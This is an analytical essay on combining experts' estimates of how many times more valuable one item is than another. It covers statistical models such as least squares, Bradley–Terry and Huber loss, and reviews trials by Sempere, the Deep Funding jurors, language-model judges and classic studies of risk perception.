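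Sempere used a simpler rule, the geometric mean over all monotonic paths, meaning routes whose steps all go up in value or all go down. There are two such paths here, so the result is √(400 × 33) = 115. This rule gives the chain the same weight as the direct answer, although the chain combines three answers that could each be wrong. If the errors are independent and equally large, the chain's variance is three times as high, so least squares gives it a third of the direct answer's weight. The choice of rule matters less when the routes roughly agree. In Sempere's example, chains of three, two and one answers gave 60, 20 and 25, which least squares combines to 28 and the geometric mean to 31. Ryan Carey, commenting on *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, suggested least squares on a logarithmic scale some months before Moss worked it out in full.

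The figure of 62 still depends on the equal weights. If Yagudin's errors were twice as large for the two big ratios as for the two small ones, the best estimate would be about 90. Four answers aren't enough to tell which assumption is right.

### When judges only say which item is better

Older methods ask for less. In the models of Thurstone and of Bradley and Terry, the judge picks the better of two items, and the analyst infers the distance between them from how often each one wins. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, write both models as

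probability that i beats j = F((w(i) − w(j))/σ)

where w is an item's score and F is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Thurstone's F is the cumulative normal curve, and Bradley and Terry's is the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The Bradley–Terry model measures the distance between items in units of σ, the size of the noise in the comparisons. If one item wins 10 comparisons out of 11, the model puts the two 2.3σ apart. If the scores are natural logarithms of value, the better item is worth 10 times as much when σ is 1, about 3 times as much when σ is 0.5, and 100 times as much when σ is 2. An analyst cannot distinguish these cases from the choices alone, and Shah and colleagues assume that σ is already known. An item with ten times the Bradley–Terry "strength" of another therefore has ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison between them, but is not necessarily worth ten times as much.

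Choices also give almost no information about the size of very large ratios. Under Thurstone's model with a σ of 0.87, a judge would prefer the worse of two items less than once in a billion comparisons if the better one were worth 300 times as much, and even less often if it were worth 3,000 times as much. In both cases the analyst sees the same item win every time. Shah and colleagues prove that the possible error grows without limit unless the analyst can assume a maximum gap in quality. Adding items of intermediate value helps, provided each item sometimes loses to the next one down.

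People choose between items quickly and fairly reliably. Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 workers on each. Some workers chose between items, and others gave each item a number, which the researchers converted into choices. The converted choices contained more errors in six of the seven tasks (17% against 6% in the task on areas of circles), and choosing was faster in all seven. This suggests using ratio questions to set the unit and adding quicker choices between items of similar value.

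A model can be labelled with another model's name. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a contestant called duemelin described an entry as "a classic Bradley-Terry implementation", but it fitted jurors' stated log ratios by least squares, which is Moss's model.

### Protection against wild answers

Least squares penalises an answer by the square of its distance from the fitted scale, so one very distant answer can outweigh many good ones. The Huber loss limits this. For a gap r and a chosen threshold k,

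- loss = r²/2 when r is between −k and k
- loss = k|r| − k²/2 when r is outside that range

The penalty is quadratic for gaps below the threshold, as in least squares, and linear above it, so a gap of 7 has no more influence on the fit than a gap of 2.

Suppose a judge answers the same question five times, with 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50,000. Least squares gives the geometric mean, 125, about three times the highest of the four ordinary answers. Huber loss with k = 1 in natural logarithms gives 36, and the median is 30. Moss recommends robust regression of this kind because of Leech's outliers.

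Robust methods only work if enough other answers contradict an outlying answer, and Yagudin's loop has too few. If an analyst minimised the absolute gaps in that loop, the usual robust alternative to minimising their squares, every value of M from 33 to 400 would fit equally well.

They can also produce results that the judges reject. *Deep Funding* describes a programme that uses jurors' comparisons to divide money among open-source software projects. It reports that the pilot, which used Huber loss, gave one repository 30% of the total weight, which jurors did not find reasonable. The choice of formula greatly affected how much projects received.

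Another option is to exclude erratic judges. In the same programme, a team posting in the same thread as duemelin tried dropping jurors whose comparisons among three items were inconsistent, and its predictions got worse. The team thought data were too scarce to discard any. It used ridge regression, which pulls in extreme estimates by penalising values far from the centre. Ridge regression returns an answer even when no comparisons connect separate groups of items, but the gap between those groups then comes from the penalty rather than from any judge's answers.

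### How many comparisons a given accuracy needs

Bozóki and Tsyganok point out that the least squares equations are the same as those for an electrical circuit in which each comparison is a resistor. If each resistor is one ohm, the variance of a fitted log ratio is σ² times the resistance between the two items. The resistance, and so the variance, is lower when more chains of comparisons connect the items and when those chains are shorter. If *n* comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs of *d* items, the resistance between any two items is (d − 1)/n.

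Based on this, the next table shows how many comparisons among 15 items are needed to estimate a ratio to within a factor of 2 in either direction with 95% confidence, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Which pairs the judge compares | Ratio in question | σ = 0.87 | σ = 2.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | Any two items | 85 | 552 |
| Each item with the reference item | Two items other than the reference | 170 | 1,104 |
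| Each item with the next in a chain | The two ends | 1,187 | 7,724 |

Even the best design requires more than twice as many answers as Leech gave. Halving the error on the logarithmic scale takes four times as many comparisons.

Shah and colleagues prove more general bounds that show the same pattern. For a good design, the total squared error over all items grows as *d*²/*n*, and for a chain it grows at least as fast as *d*³/*n*. Comparing everything with one reference item counts as a good design, since it loses only a constant factor. In three experiments with 140 workers each, comparing all pairs generally gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest. The bounds for choices scale with *d* and *n* as the bounds for ratios do, but their constants get worse as the range of quality widens, so they are of little use for items whose values differ by a factor of thousands.

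Resistance also affects error when judges choose between items. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) proves that when judges compare each linked pair many times, the overall relative error in Bradley–Terry estimates scales with the square root of the network's resistance. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) relates the error for each pair to the resistance between those two items.

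A ladder of reference items is a chain, so it has this drawback too. For a 15-item ladder to estimate the ratio between its two ends as well as comparing all pairs would, the judge's errors when comparing neighbours would have to be only about a quarter as large as when comparing items in general. Adding a few comparisons that skip several rungs would make the estimate considerably more precise.

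### Pooling several judges

With several judges, the analyst also has to decide how to average their estimates. Much of the evidence on this comes from crowds guessing facts. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Switzerland.

| Question | Truth | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
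|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Length of border with Italy | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| New immigrants to Zurich | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes in 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than the individual guesses in only 21.3% of cases, while the geometric mean, judged on a logarithmic scale, was closer in 77.1%. Most students guessed too low and a few far too high, as in a log-normal distribution. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* tested whether guesses followed this distribution on 32 questions and could not reject it for 84% of them.

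In *Crowd control*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) think that the logarithms of the estimates fit a Laplace distribution better than a bell curve. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and the median is the best estimate of its centre. Yet in the Zurich data the geometric mean beat the median on five of the six questions. The two never differed by more than a factor of about 1.5, so either will do for a funder worried about factors of 100.

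Neither the geometric mean nor the median removes an error that everyone shares. All six geometric means and all six medians in the table are too low. Jayles and colleagues found that the logarithm of the median guess was only about 0.9 times the logarithm of the truth, so if the true value were one million, a crowd's median guess would typically be about 250,000. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that the standard argument for averaging requires unbiased judges whose errors are not positively correlated. Six researchers who know one another and read the same things probably do not meet that condition.

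Moss pools judges with a mixed-effects model. Each judge has their own βs, scattered around a common set, and each answer is a noisy report of that judge's βs. The model separates disagreement between judges from inconsistency within them, which a plain geometric mean does not. Leech's answers alone gave Shannon's paper a 95% interval of 135 to 150,000 times the reference item, and the pooled interval was 44 to 10,740. Moss suspected the pooled interval was still wrong, partly because the model treats every item as equally hard to judge. The model also uses a single σ for everyone, so Leech's inconsistent answers inflate the estimated noise in the other judges' answers. Six judges are also very few for estimating how much judges vary.

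### The judge who may be right about a huge value

Five judges say that a project is worth 10 times the reference item, and a sixth says 10,000 times. The median is 10, the geometric mean is 32 and the arithmetic mean is 1,675. One objection to using the median or geometric mean is that they nearly discard the estimate of the sixth judge, who may be the only one to have noticed why the project matters.

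Whether the objection succeeds depends on why the sixth judge disagrees. If the sixth judge's answer is a mistake, the project is worth about 10. If the judges hold rival theories, the funder should ask how likely the sixth is to be right. If the project is worth 10,000 with probability *p* and 10 otherwise, its expected value is 10 + 9,990*p*. Using the arithmetic mean is equivalent to setting *p* at 1 in 6, while using the geometric mean is equivalent to setting it at about 1 in 460, which is very low for a judge the funder thought worth consulting.

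The Zurich results favour the geometric mean, but the students were guessing at public facts, such as the length of the Italian border, and probably few had special knowledge of them. An expert on a research field may well know something that the other judges don't. The geometric mean also gives a single pessimist far more influence than the arithmetic mean does, and a single optimist far less. If the sixth judge had said 0.01, the geometric mean would have fallen from 10 to 3.2, while the arithmetic mean would have fallen only to 8.3.

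The geometric mean is a sensible default for repeated answers from one judge, where the differences are mostly noise. When judges disagree widely, a funder would do better to ask the dissenter for reasons and then choose *p* openly. Sempere later switched to mixing the judges' probability distributions because some of their averages were not positive. Mixing also keeps the dissenter's view as a separate possibility.

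### Judges who use wider ranges

Sempere calculated that Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude and Leech's 12.6, with an average of 7.6 for the six researchers. If all six had put the same items at the top and bottom, Leech would have accounted for 28% of the spread in the pooled logarithms and Moorhouse for 11%. An arithmetic mean would give Leech's wider range much more influence. If the reference item lay in the middle of both their ranges, Moorhouse's top item would be worth about 350 and Leech's about 2 million. The arithmetic mean of the two would be about 1 million, half of Leech's figure, while the geometric mean would be about 27,000.

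A judge whose estimates span a wide range also has more influence on how the items are ranked. If one judge says X is worth 1,000 times Y and another says Y is worth 10 times X, the geometric mean makes X worth 10 times Y.

Commenters on *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* proposed rescaling each judge's scores to have the same average and spread. If the analyst does this to the logarithms of the scores, a dispute like the one over X and Y can end in a tie. But the rescaling also removes each judge's opinion about how unequal the items are, which is what a funder asked for. The analyst then has to choose a new spread, and the judges' average spread is no better founded than the answers it came from.

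Sempere preferred to convert each judge's values into shares of that judge's total. This stops anyone from dominating by using large numbers, but it compresses the scale. If one judge values three items at 1, 30 and 2,000 and another values them at 1, 5 and 40, averaging the shares puts the top item at 83 times the bottom one, while the geometric mean puts it at 283 times. The second judge's narrower range gives the bottom item a much larger share, which makes up nearly all of that item's average.

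No normalisation can show whether Moorhouse's range was too narrow or Leech's too wide. For that, the judges would also have to compare some items whose true ratios the analyst already knows.

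## What happened when experts compared projects by ratio

In three trials between 2022 and 2026, people who knew a field estimated how many times as valuable one project was as another. In the first, six researchers compared documents. In the second, four of the same researchers and two others compared AI safety grants. In the third, jurors compared software projects, and their answers helped determine how much money each project would get. Nobody knows the true values of these projects, so the trials can show how well people agree with one another and with themselves, but not how accurate their estimates are.

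### Agreement on order but not on size

In March 2022, Sempere had six researchers (Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and Ozzie Gooen) each spend one to two hours comparing 15 documents, which ranged from a forum comment to Shannon's paper. He hoped they would agree closely enough for their pooled answers to define a unit of research value. Forecasters could then predict how the group would rate a new project, and a funder could act on the prediction. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* reports that the answers were so inconsistent that Sempere put the plan aside until he had better ways of asking.

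The researchers ranked the documents in much the same order, with some exceptions. Zhang rated one of his own forum posts much higher than the others did, though his rating of another of his posts was among the lower ones. Moorhouse rated a database of organisations higher than the others did.

The experts disagreed far more about the size of the differences in value than about the ranking. Moorhouse's estimates spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, so he valued his top document at about 130,000 times his bottom one. Leech's spanned 12.6, a ratio of about 4 trillion. With fifteen documents, two judges can agree on which is better in all 105 pairs and still disagree by a factor of millions about how much better.

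Leech defended his wide range in a comment on the post, arguing that *Superintelligence* had 100,000 times as many readers as a stub article in the trial, dealt with an issue at least 1,000 times as important, and made 1,000 times as many new points. Multiplied together, these estimates put the two items 11 orders of magnitude apart. But when Moss fitted a scale to Leech's 36 quick comparisons, the gap was about 7 orders, thousands of times smaller. Neither method is obviously right, because the first multiplies three round guesses and the second averages over comparisons that contradict each other.

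Moss also measured how well the six experts agreed, using Lin's concordance coefficient, which equals 1 when they give identical values and falls when their values differ in order, spread or average. On the logarithmic scale, the coefficient was 0.70 for all six. For pairs, it ranged from 0.40 (Moorhouse and Leech) to 0.91 (Leech and Yagudin).

Moss was impressed by this level of agreement, while Sempere worried that he was putting garbage in and getting garbage out. Both reactions are reasonable. The documents were so different that any sensible judges would largely agree on the pattern, and a coefficient of 0.70 still leaves room for large errors. On average, the group's values spanned 7.6 orders of magnitude. If the logarithms of 15 values with that span follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 2.2 orders. The 30% of the variance that the judges do not share then has a standard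 deviation of 1.2 orders, or a factor of 16.

The coefficient also depends on the arbitrary choice of reference item. Moss set the same reference paper to 1 for every judge, so a judge with an unusual opinion of that paper has an unusual average for everything else. A different reference item would change the averages and the concordance, even though the ratios between the documents would stay the same.

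Moss's pooled 95% interval for the value of Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times that of the reference paper, a 244-fold range. When Moss allowed for correlations between a judge's opinions of different documents, the interval narrowed only to 68–9,602. The paper's value is hard to estimate partly because nobody knows how soon someone else would have invented information theory. Moss points out that some judges may account for this and others may not, in which case they are answering different questions.

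### The same judge, asked in two ways

Leech suggested that the researchers discuss their largest disagreements and then answer again. Sempere tried this in his next trial, described in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). Participants compared the nine grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI. These included $100,000 for AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, and $1,145,000 for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley. Leech, Yagudin, Gooen and Sevilla took part again, along with Daniel Filan and an anonymous participant.

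This time Sempere defined "value" for the judges. They were to estimate each grant's counterfactual value ex post, and to value the grant rather than the project, since some projects could have found money elsewhere. They gave ranges instead of single numbers, in two ways.

1. In an app, they compared pairs of grants.
2. In a tree, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and then compared the reference grants with one year of work by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

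Only five of the six used both methods. In many cases, the 90% range a person gave for a grant by one method did not overlap with the range they gave by the other. For example, ranges of 10 to 100 and 500 to 1,000 would not overlap.

When a judge estimates the same grant twice, the two 90% ranges should rarely fail to overlap. If the judge is well calibrated, gives equally wide ranges both times, and makes independent errors that follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, it would happen only about 1 time in 50. If the judge made some of the same errors both times, as people usually do, it would happen even less often.

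Many of the judges' ranges spanned only one order of magnitude, which was evidently too narrow, and Sempere thought so too. He suspected that some judges were giving a range for a grant's expected value and others for its actual value, which is much less certain. The tree could also have added errors, because if a judge misplaces a reference grant by a factor of 10, every grant compared with it moves by the same factor. A funder who had used only one of the methods would have missed these problems and might have trusted the narrow ranges.

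### What an hour of discussion changed

After seeing their two sets of answers side by side, the judges each gave a best guess. One judge assigned 71% of the nine grants' total value to one grant, for research at Oxford University on the global politics of AI, and 21% to the next best. About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour, and then everyone gave new estimates by dividing roughly 100 units among the grants.

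The new estimates mostly agreed. For the Oxford grant, four of the six ranges began between 20 and 48 and ended between 90 and 233. The other two were −16 to 54, from a judge who thought the grant might have done harm, and 0.1 to 1,000. All six ranges include the values from 48 to 54, but a range as wide as 0.1 to 1,000 easily overlaps with others.

It is also hard to tell how much of the change came from the discussion. The judges reported averages before it and medians after it, and the two can differ by a large factor when ranges are wide. They had also switched to dividing units, which compresses the differences between the least valuable items. One judge read the notes instead of attending the discussion, and another had given no best guess beforehand.

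Even a clean comparison would be weak evidence about accuracy. People may converge after talking because someone knew a relevant fact, because they deferred to the most confident speaker, or because nobody wanted to argue. Sempere considered convergence a weak but positive sign. He cited Aumann's theorem, which says that rational people who start with the same beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once they know each other's current opinions. The theorem doesn't help much here, because people who defer or conform also stop disagreeing. In the Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students' guesses moved closer together when they could see one another's answers, but the group as a whole became no more accurate.

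Sempere had also given the judges a shared briefing on the grants, which included some of his own opinions. Some judges said they paid little attention to these opinions, while others found them useful. If the briefing was too generous to a grant, six judges who had read it could agree closely and all be wrong. Sempere proposed having a second group, or one person with good judgement, value the grants without seeing the first group's answers. Agreement between the two sets of answers would be much better evidence than agreement among the original judges.

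Sempere estimated that the trial took 20 to 40 hours in total, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. At that rate, it would take between 0.5 and 2 full-time staff to rate the 300 to 1,000 grants he guessed effective altruist funders make each year. He thought the method could suit small decisions, but for large ones he preferred explicit models of how a grant leads to its effects.

### Jurors with money to divide

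Deep Funding tested ratio questions on more people. The programme, based on an idea by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, divides money among the open-source projects behind the Ethereum blockchain. In its first version, an app showed a juror two random projects and asked which was more valuable to Ethereum and by what multiple. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons.

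Thirty of the jurors compared 35 core projects, such as programming languages and the programs that run the network. The other 21 compared projects from a set of 144 general software libraries that the core projects use. When exactly two jurors had judged the same pair, they chose the same winner 63% of the time for core projects and 89% of the time for libraries, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

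Allowing for sampling error, the true agreement rates could be anywhere from 51% to 74% for core projects (60 pairs) and from 73% to 96% for libraries (28 pairs). If jurors choose independently and all side with the majority at the same rate, 63% agreement means that rate is about three in four.

Many of the choices between libraries were easy because the libraries ranged from critical components to minor utilities, whereas the core projects were all important. Agreement therefore depends heavily on how different the items are, as it did for Sempere's documents. A funder choosing between the best few applicants should expect agreement closer to 63% than to 89%.

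Jurors who took longer did not give clearly different answers. The organisers had argued about whether to allow five seconds or ten minutes per pair. Jurors spent a median of 2.8 minutes per pair on core projects and 1.3 minutes on libraries. For core projects, time spent had no visible relation to the multiplier. When two jurors judged the same pair of libraries, the slower one usually gave the smaller multiplier, but the two seldom chose different winners.

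### Did the jurors exaggerate?

Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' app, describes his analysis of the trial's answers in *Lessons from Building Verdict* (2026). The jurors' median multiplier was 5, but on the single scale that best fitted all their answers, the median ratio between projects was only 1.8. Niemerg calls this "multiplier inflation" and concludes that jurors overstated differences by a factor of about 3.

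Disagreement among jurors may also have caused the gap. Niemerg also found that jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which project was better, and opposite answers cancel out when an analyst fits one scale to them. Suppose six jurors say project A is worth 5 times as much as project B, and four say B is worth 5 times as much as A. The least squares estimate is that A is worth 5^(0.6 − 0.4), or about 1.4, times as much as B, although nobody gave a multiplier below 5.

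The table extends this example under the assumption that every juror answers 5 and each pair is equally contested. The Huber column uses a threshold of 1 in natural logarithms.

| How often two jurors agree on the winner | Jurors choosing the favourite | Fitted ratio, least squares | Fitted ratio, Huber loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 82% | 90% | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 60% | 72% | 2.1 | 3.4 |
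| 52% | 60% | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The third row matches the disagreement that Niemerg found. With least squares, disagreement alone would reduce a median of 5 to about 2.1, so exaggeration would explain only a further factor of about 1.1. With Huber loss, exaggeration would explain a factor of 1.9. *Deep Funding* reports that the programme used Huber loss for its prediction market and squared error for its modelling contest. With either method, the jurors exaggerated by less than Niemerg's factor of 3, and they may hardly have exaggerated at all.

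The right reading also depends on why the jurors disagreed. If the two projects are about equal and the jurors are guessing, "5 times" is an exaggeration whichever project they favor. If one juror cares most about security and another about ease of use, both may be reporting their opinions accurately, in which case the fitted ratio of 1.4 is a compromise that neither of them holds.

Answers from a single juror offer a clearer test, because one person's answers can't cancel out in this way. If a juror inflates every answer by the same factor, a chain of comparisons includes that factor several times and a direct comparison includes it once, so the chain gives a larger ratio. David Gasquez, who entered the modelling contest, found that no juror ranked projects in a circle, but that their multipliers were inconsistent. He gives the example of a juror who says A is 3 times better than B and B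 is 2 times better than C, but A is only 2 times better than C. Multiplying the first two answers gives 6 instead of 2, which is what would happen if the juror tripled every ratio. Yagudin's chain of 400 against a direct answer of 33 fits the same pattern, with an inflation factor of about 3.5.

Two examples are weak evidence because people tend to report the inconsistencies that stand out. In Ellermeier and Faulhammer's loudness experiment, the discrepancy was in the opposite direction. The organisers have published 628 of the trial's comparisons, so an analyst could count how often a juror's chains exceed the direct answers, which would settle much of the question. This test would not detect a juror who squared every ratio, because squared ratios remain consistent with one another.

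The modelling contests cannot settle whether jurors exaggerate the differences between projects, because contestants are scored on how well they predict jurors' answers. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a thread from the programme's second round, one contestant describes making the weights more and more unequal and improving the score at every step, up to the point where Solidity, the main language for Ethereum programs, had 37% of the total weight. This suggests that the jurors' answers imply large differences between projects, but it doesn't show that those differences are real.

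The organisers hoped that a prediction market would correct some of the jurors' errors. Traders bet on the weights that jurors' answers will produce. *Deep Funding* argues that if traders don't know how the jurors are biased, their best guess will be a project's true value. But traders can study published comparisons, and if they see that jurors tend to answer 5, they can profit by predicting 5.

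### How much one juror can change

One juror said that Solidity was worth 999 times as much as Remix, a tool for writing Solidity programs. Niemerg reports that Solidity received about 25% of the funding after the programme combined this answer with all the others. The juror may not have intended that, and couldn't see the effect in the app.

Solidity would have ranked near the top without that one answer, so the answer doesn't account for the whole 25%. duemelin, who fitted a scale to the trial's comparisons by least squares, gave Solidity 10.5%. The difference between 10.5% and 25% may come from the choice of comparisons, the formula or the 999. The trial's payments followed another set of weights. Drips, the platform that distributed the money, says on its *Ethereum Deep Funding* page that the split came from the contest's winning model, which the organisers had judged against 629 comparisons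 from about 40 jurors.

To measure each juror's influence, Gasquez removed one juror at a time and refitted the weights, using 407 of the comparisons. Removing one juror, who had made just 17 comparisons, changed the projects' weights by 34% on average. Removing the next most influential juror changed them by about 5%. The first juror had used extreme multipliers, and there was often no other juror to contradict them, since 252 of the 321 pairs had been judged only once.

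duemelin's fit gives an idea of how noisy the answers were. Its mean squared error was 4.22 in natural logarithms, so a typical answer differed from the fitted scale by a factor of about 8. That is larger than the median multiplier itself. Most of Sempere's researchers differed from their own scales by a factor of about 2.4, but duemelin's figure also includes disagreement between jurors.

### A better app and too few jurors

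Niemerg's new app, Verdict, opened to the public in December 2025 for a second round with $350,000 to divide among 98 projects. Jurors first chose the three projects they thought most valuable. The app added seven others at random, and the jurors could swap any they didn't want. They could skip comparisons and could read a short summary of each project, the feature they praised most.

Two of Niemerg's ideas failed. He wanted jurors to name the least valuable project, so that each juror's scale would have two ends, but they found this uncomfortable and would have had to read the whole list to do it. He also thought of asking for a project similar in value to a given one, because close comparisons are the most informative, but jurors found this harder than comparing two random projects. Judges may therefore have trouble building their own ladder of reference items.

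The organisers considered dropping the multiplier and asking only which project was better. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, their report on the second round, explains that they kept it to avoid spreading the money too thinly and to prevent teams from gaining by splitting one project into several. These are reasons to want unequal payments, but they do not show that jurors can judge multiples accurately.

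The main problem was finding jurors. Buterin shared the announcement with his followers, but after about three months there had been only some 50 logins, and roughly 20 people had completed the full process. Most answers came from people whom Devansh Mehta, the programme's lead, had contacted personally. The best ones came when he met with a project's maintainer or called them. Niemerg concluded that motivation mattered more than the app's design.

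His proposed remedy is to pay a project only if someone from it has served as a juror. That would bring in people who know the software well, but they would be helping to decide how much their own project and its rivals receive. The organisers' committee of three is a partial safeguard because it accepts only judgements with strong written reasons, though the organisers acknowledge that this gives it a lot of power over the result.

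When the organisers reported, the second round had produced about 200 comparisons of core projects. Even if jurors had spread these as evenly as possible over the 98 projects, and their errors were as large as in duemelin's fit, the ratio between any two projects would be uncertain by a factor of about 16 in either direction. The actual coverage was worse than that. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, written by a contestant, describes a file from June 2026 that contained 171 comparisons and left out 39 projects. The organisers planned to publish all the evaluations and set the payments at the end of the next round, GG25, and no final allocation appears to be public yet.

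### Language models as judges

Because there were so few human answers, the organisers and contestants turned to language models. For the first contest, Gasquez had nine models compare the projects in pairs, which gave him 612 comparisons, about as many as the jurors had made. Weights based on the models' comparisons led the public leaderboard for most of the contest without using any of the jurors' answers, and adding those answers did not improve the score.

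This is a good but modest result for the models. Gasquez found that fitting weights to the jurors' published comparisons would have been enough to place in the top three. The contest also measured only how well models predict jurors' judgments. A model exposed to the same discussions as the jurors may reproduce their opinions about which projects matter, including the mistaken ones.

Like people, models seem to have more trouble judging how much projects differ in value than ranking them. A contestant in the second round tested Anthropic's Claude on projects whose weights had already been set by the jurors' comparisons. The contestant wrote that models "often understood the story but missed the magnitude". They gave too much weight to some of the programs that run the network, because that category sounds important, and too little to some languages and tools. They could give 0.2% to a project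 worth several percent on the jurors' scale. The contestant used the jurors' comparisons wherever they existed and reviewed the other 39 projects by hand.

Niemerg tried to simulate the ten most active jurors with a language model. The simulated jurors tended to choose whichever project the prompt listed first and to give round multipliers such as 5 regardless of the real difference. An analyst can cancel out the order bias by presenting each pair in both orders. The rounding is harder to correct because an answer of 5 may stand for 2 or for 50, and asking the model repeatedly would not help, since it would round the same way each time.

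Instructions can shape the numbers as well. Niemerg's prompt for comparing libraries told the model to use 2 to 5 for similar libraries and 1,000 to 10,000 in extreme cases, so the prompt supplied much of the scale the model was supposed to estimate. Hardin and Birnbaum found that people's ratios also follow the examples in the instructions, so a careful analyst would run the same comparisons with several sets of examples.

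The greatest risk in Deep Funding's use of models is that they influence the human answers. Verdict shows a model's choice, multiplier and reasons beside each pair of projects. To overcome the faults of the simulated jurors, Niemerg gave this model a ratio calculated from Gasquez's weights and told it to disagree with it less than 10% of the time. Its recommendation is therefore mostly Gasquez's opinion with an explanation added. The project summaries also reflect some of that opinion, because Niemerg told the model that wrote them how highly each project ranked.

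He intended the suggestions to give jurors a sense of what a reasonable multiplier looks like, which they had lacked in the first trial. But a juror who is unsure may accept the suggested number. If that happens often, the jurors' answers will agree with Gasquez's weights whether or not the weights are right, and anyone who uses those answers to check a model will partly be checking it against another model. The effect may be stronger for libraries, where maintainers see a table filled in with suggested weights and correct perhaps four to seven entries. A maintainer could leave an entry alone because they approve of it or because they lack the time to correct it.

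The organisers could measure how much the model's suggestions influence jurors by hiding them from a random half of the jurors. Alternatively, the app could ask for each juror's own answer before showing the model's, then record any change. Jurors would still get a second opinion, and their first answers would be independent enough to test the models against.

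## How accurate people are about very large ratios

Saying that project A is worth 100 times as much as project B is a claim about size, whereas giving odds of 100 to 1 that A is better is a claim about certainty. A judge might be nearly certain that A is better but think it only 1.5 times as good, or might guess that A is worth 1,000 times as much as B while admitting a one-in-three chance that it is worth less. Psychologists have tested both skills on questions with known answers, often about causes of death in the United States.

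### Judging size

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked 111 college students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters to compare 106 pairs of causes of death. The researchers considered the League members among the best-informed people in town. For each pair, participants chose the more likely cause and wrote how many times as likely it was. The true ratios ranged from about 1.25 to about 100,000. Participants could write any number, and the answer sheet showed a logarithmic scale with every power of ten from 1 to 1,000,000, so the format did not discourage large answers.

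The table groups some of the published results by the size of the true ratio. It gives the average share of people who chose the right cause and the geometric mean of the stated ratios. A ratio stated for the wrong cause counts as its reciprocal, so "5 times" becomes 0.2.

| True ratio | Pairs | Students choosing correctly | League members choosing correctly | Students' stated ratio | League members' stated ratio |
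|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 22 | 50% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| About 10 | 10 | 73% | 81% | 5.6 | 11 |
| About 100 | 10 | 82% | 87% | 24 | 66 |
| About 1,000 | 7 | 86% | 91% | 35 | 140 |
| About 10,000 | 6 | 94% | 98% | 480 | 2,800 |
| About 100,000 | 4 | 96% | 98% | 500 | 2,100 |

When one cause was far more common than the other, people usually identified it correctly but estimated the ratio poorly. Neither group distinguished a ratio of 10,000 from a ratio of 100,000 in its answers.

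If people judged ratios perfectly, a line through their answers plotted against the true ratios on logarithmic scales would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.70 for the League and 0.57 for the students. When the true ratio rose tenfold, the League's stated ratio rose about fivefold and the students' less than fourfold. On these lines, the League would state a true ratio of 3 as about 4 and a true ratio of 3,000 as about 550. The students would state the same ratios as about 3 and 130.

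Estimates for individual pairs could be much further from the line. Asthma killed 920 times as many people as botulism, but the students put the ratio at 1.5. Car accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, and the students put that ratio at 356. Stroke killed nearly twice as many people as all accidents combined, yet the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as stroke.

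These are group averages, and individuals did worse. The median student was off by a factor of 22.5 and the median League member by a factor of 17.6. Someone who answered "1" every time, claiming that all causes of death are equally common, would have been off by a factor of about 24 (the geometric mean of the true ratios). If Lichtenstein and colleagues averaged individual errors in the same way, the median student did only slightly better than that. The students knew something about which causes were more common, but their numbers were so far off that they lost most of the benefit.

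Asking for a ratio was still generally more accurate than asking for two separate numbers when the true ratio was 10 or more, but less accurate when it was smaller. Another 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause after learning either that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year or that electrocution killed 1,000. Those who saw the larger number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. For botulism, which killed about 2 people a year, the two groups' geometric means were 379 and 88. Dividing each group's estimate for stroke by its estimate for botulism gives ratios of 28 and 54. People who were asked for the ratio directly said 106, and the true ratio was 102,000.

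### Consistent answers that were wrong

An analyst who doesn't know the true ratios can check only whether the estimates agree with one another, and the students' estimates agreed closely. They said that accidents were 26.3 times as common as stroke and that stroke was 10.5 times as common as emphysema, which implies a ratio of 276 between accidents and emphysema. When they compared accidents with emphysema directly, they said 269. But stroke is more common than accidents, so their first estimate was in the wrong direction even though the three estimates were nearly consistent.

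This was typical of the 18 such loops that Lichtenstein and colleagues checked in each group. The direct answer correlated with the product of the other two at 0.99 for students and 0.97 for League members. Individuals were also consistent, at least about order, and the median person ranked the causes without contradiction in 17 of the 18 loops. Moss's measure of inconsistency, σ, would have been a poor guide to accuracy here.

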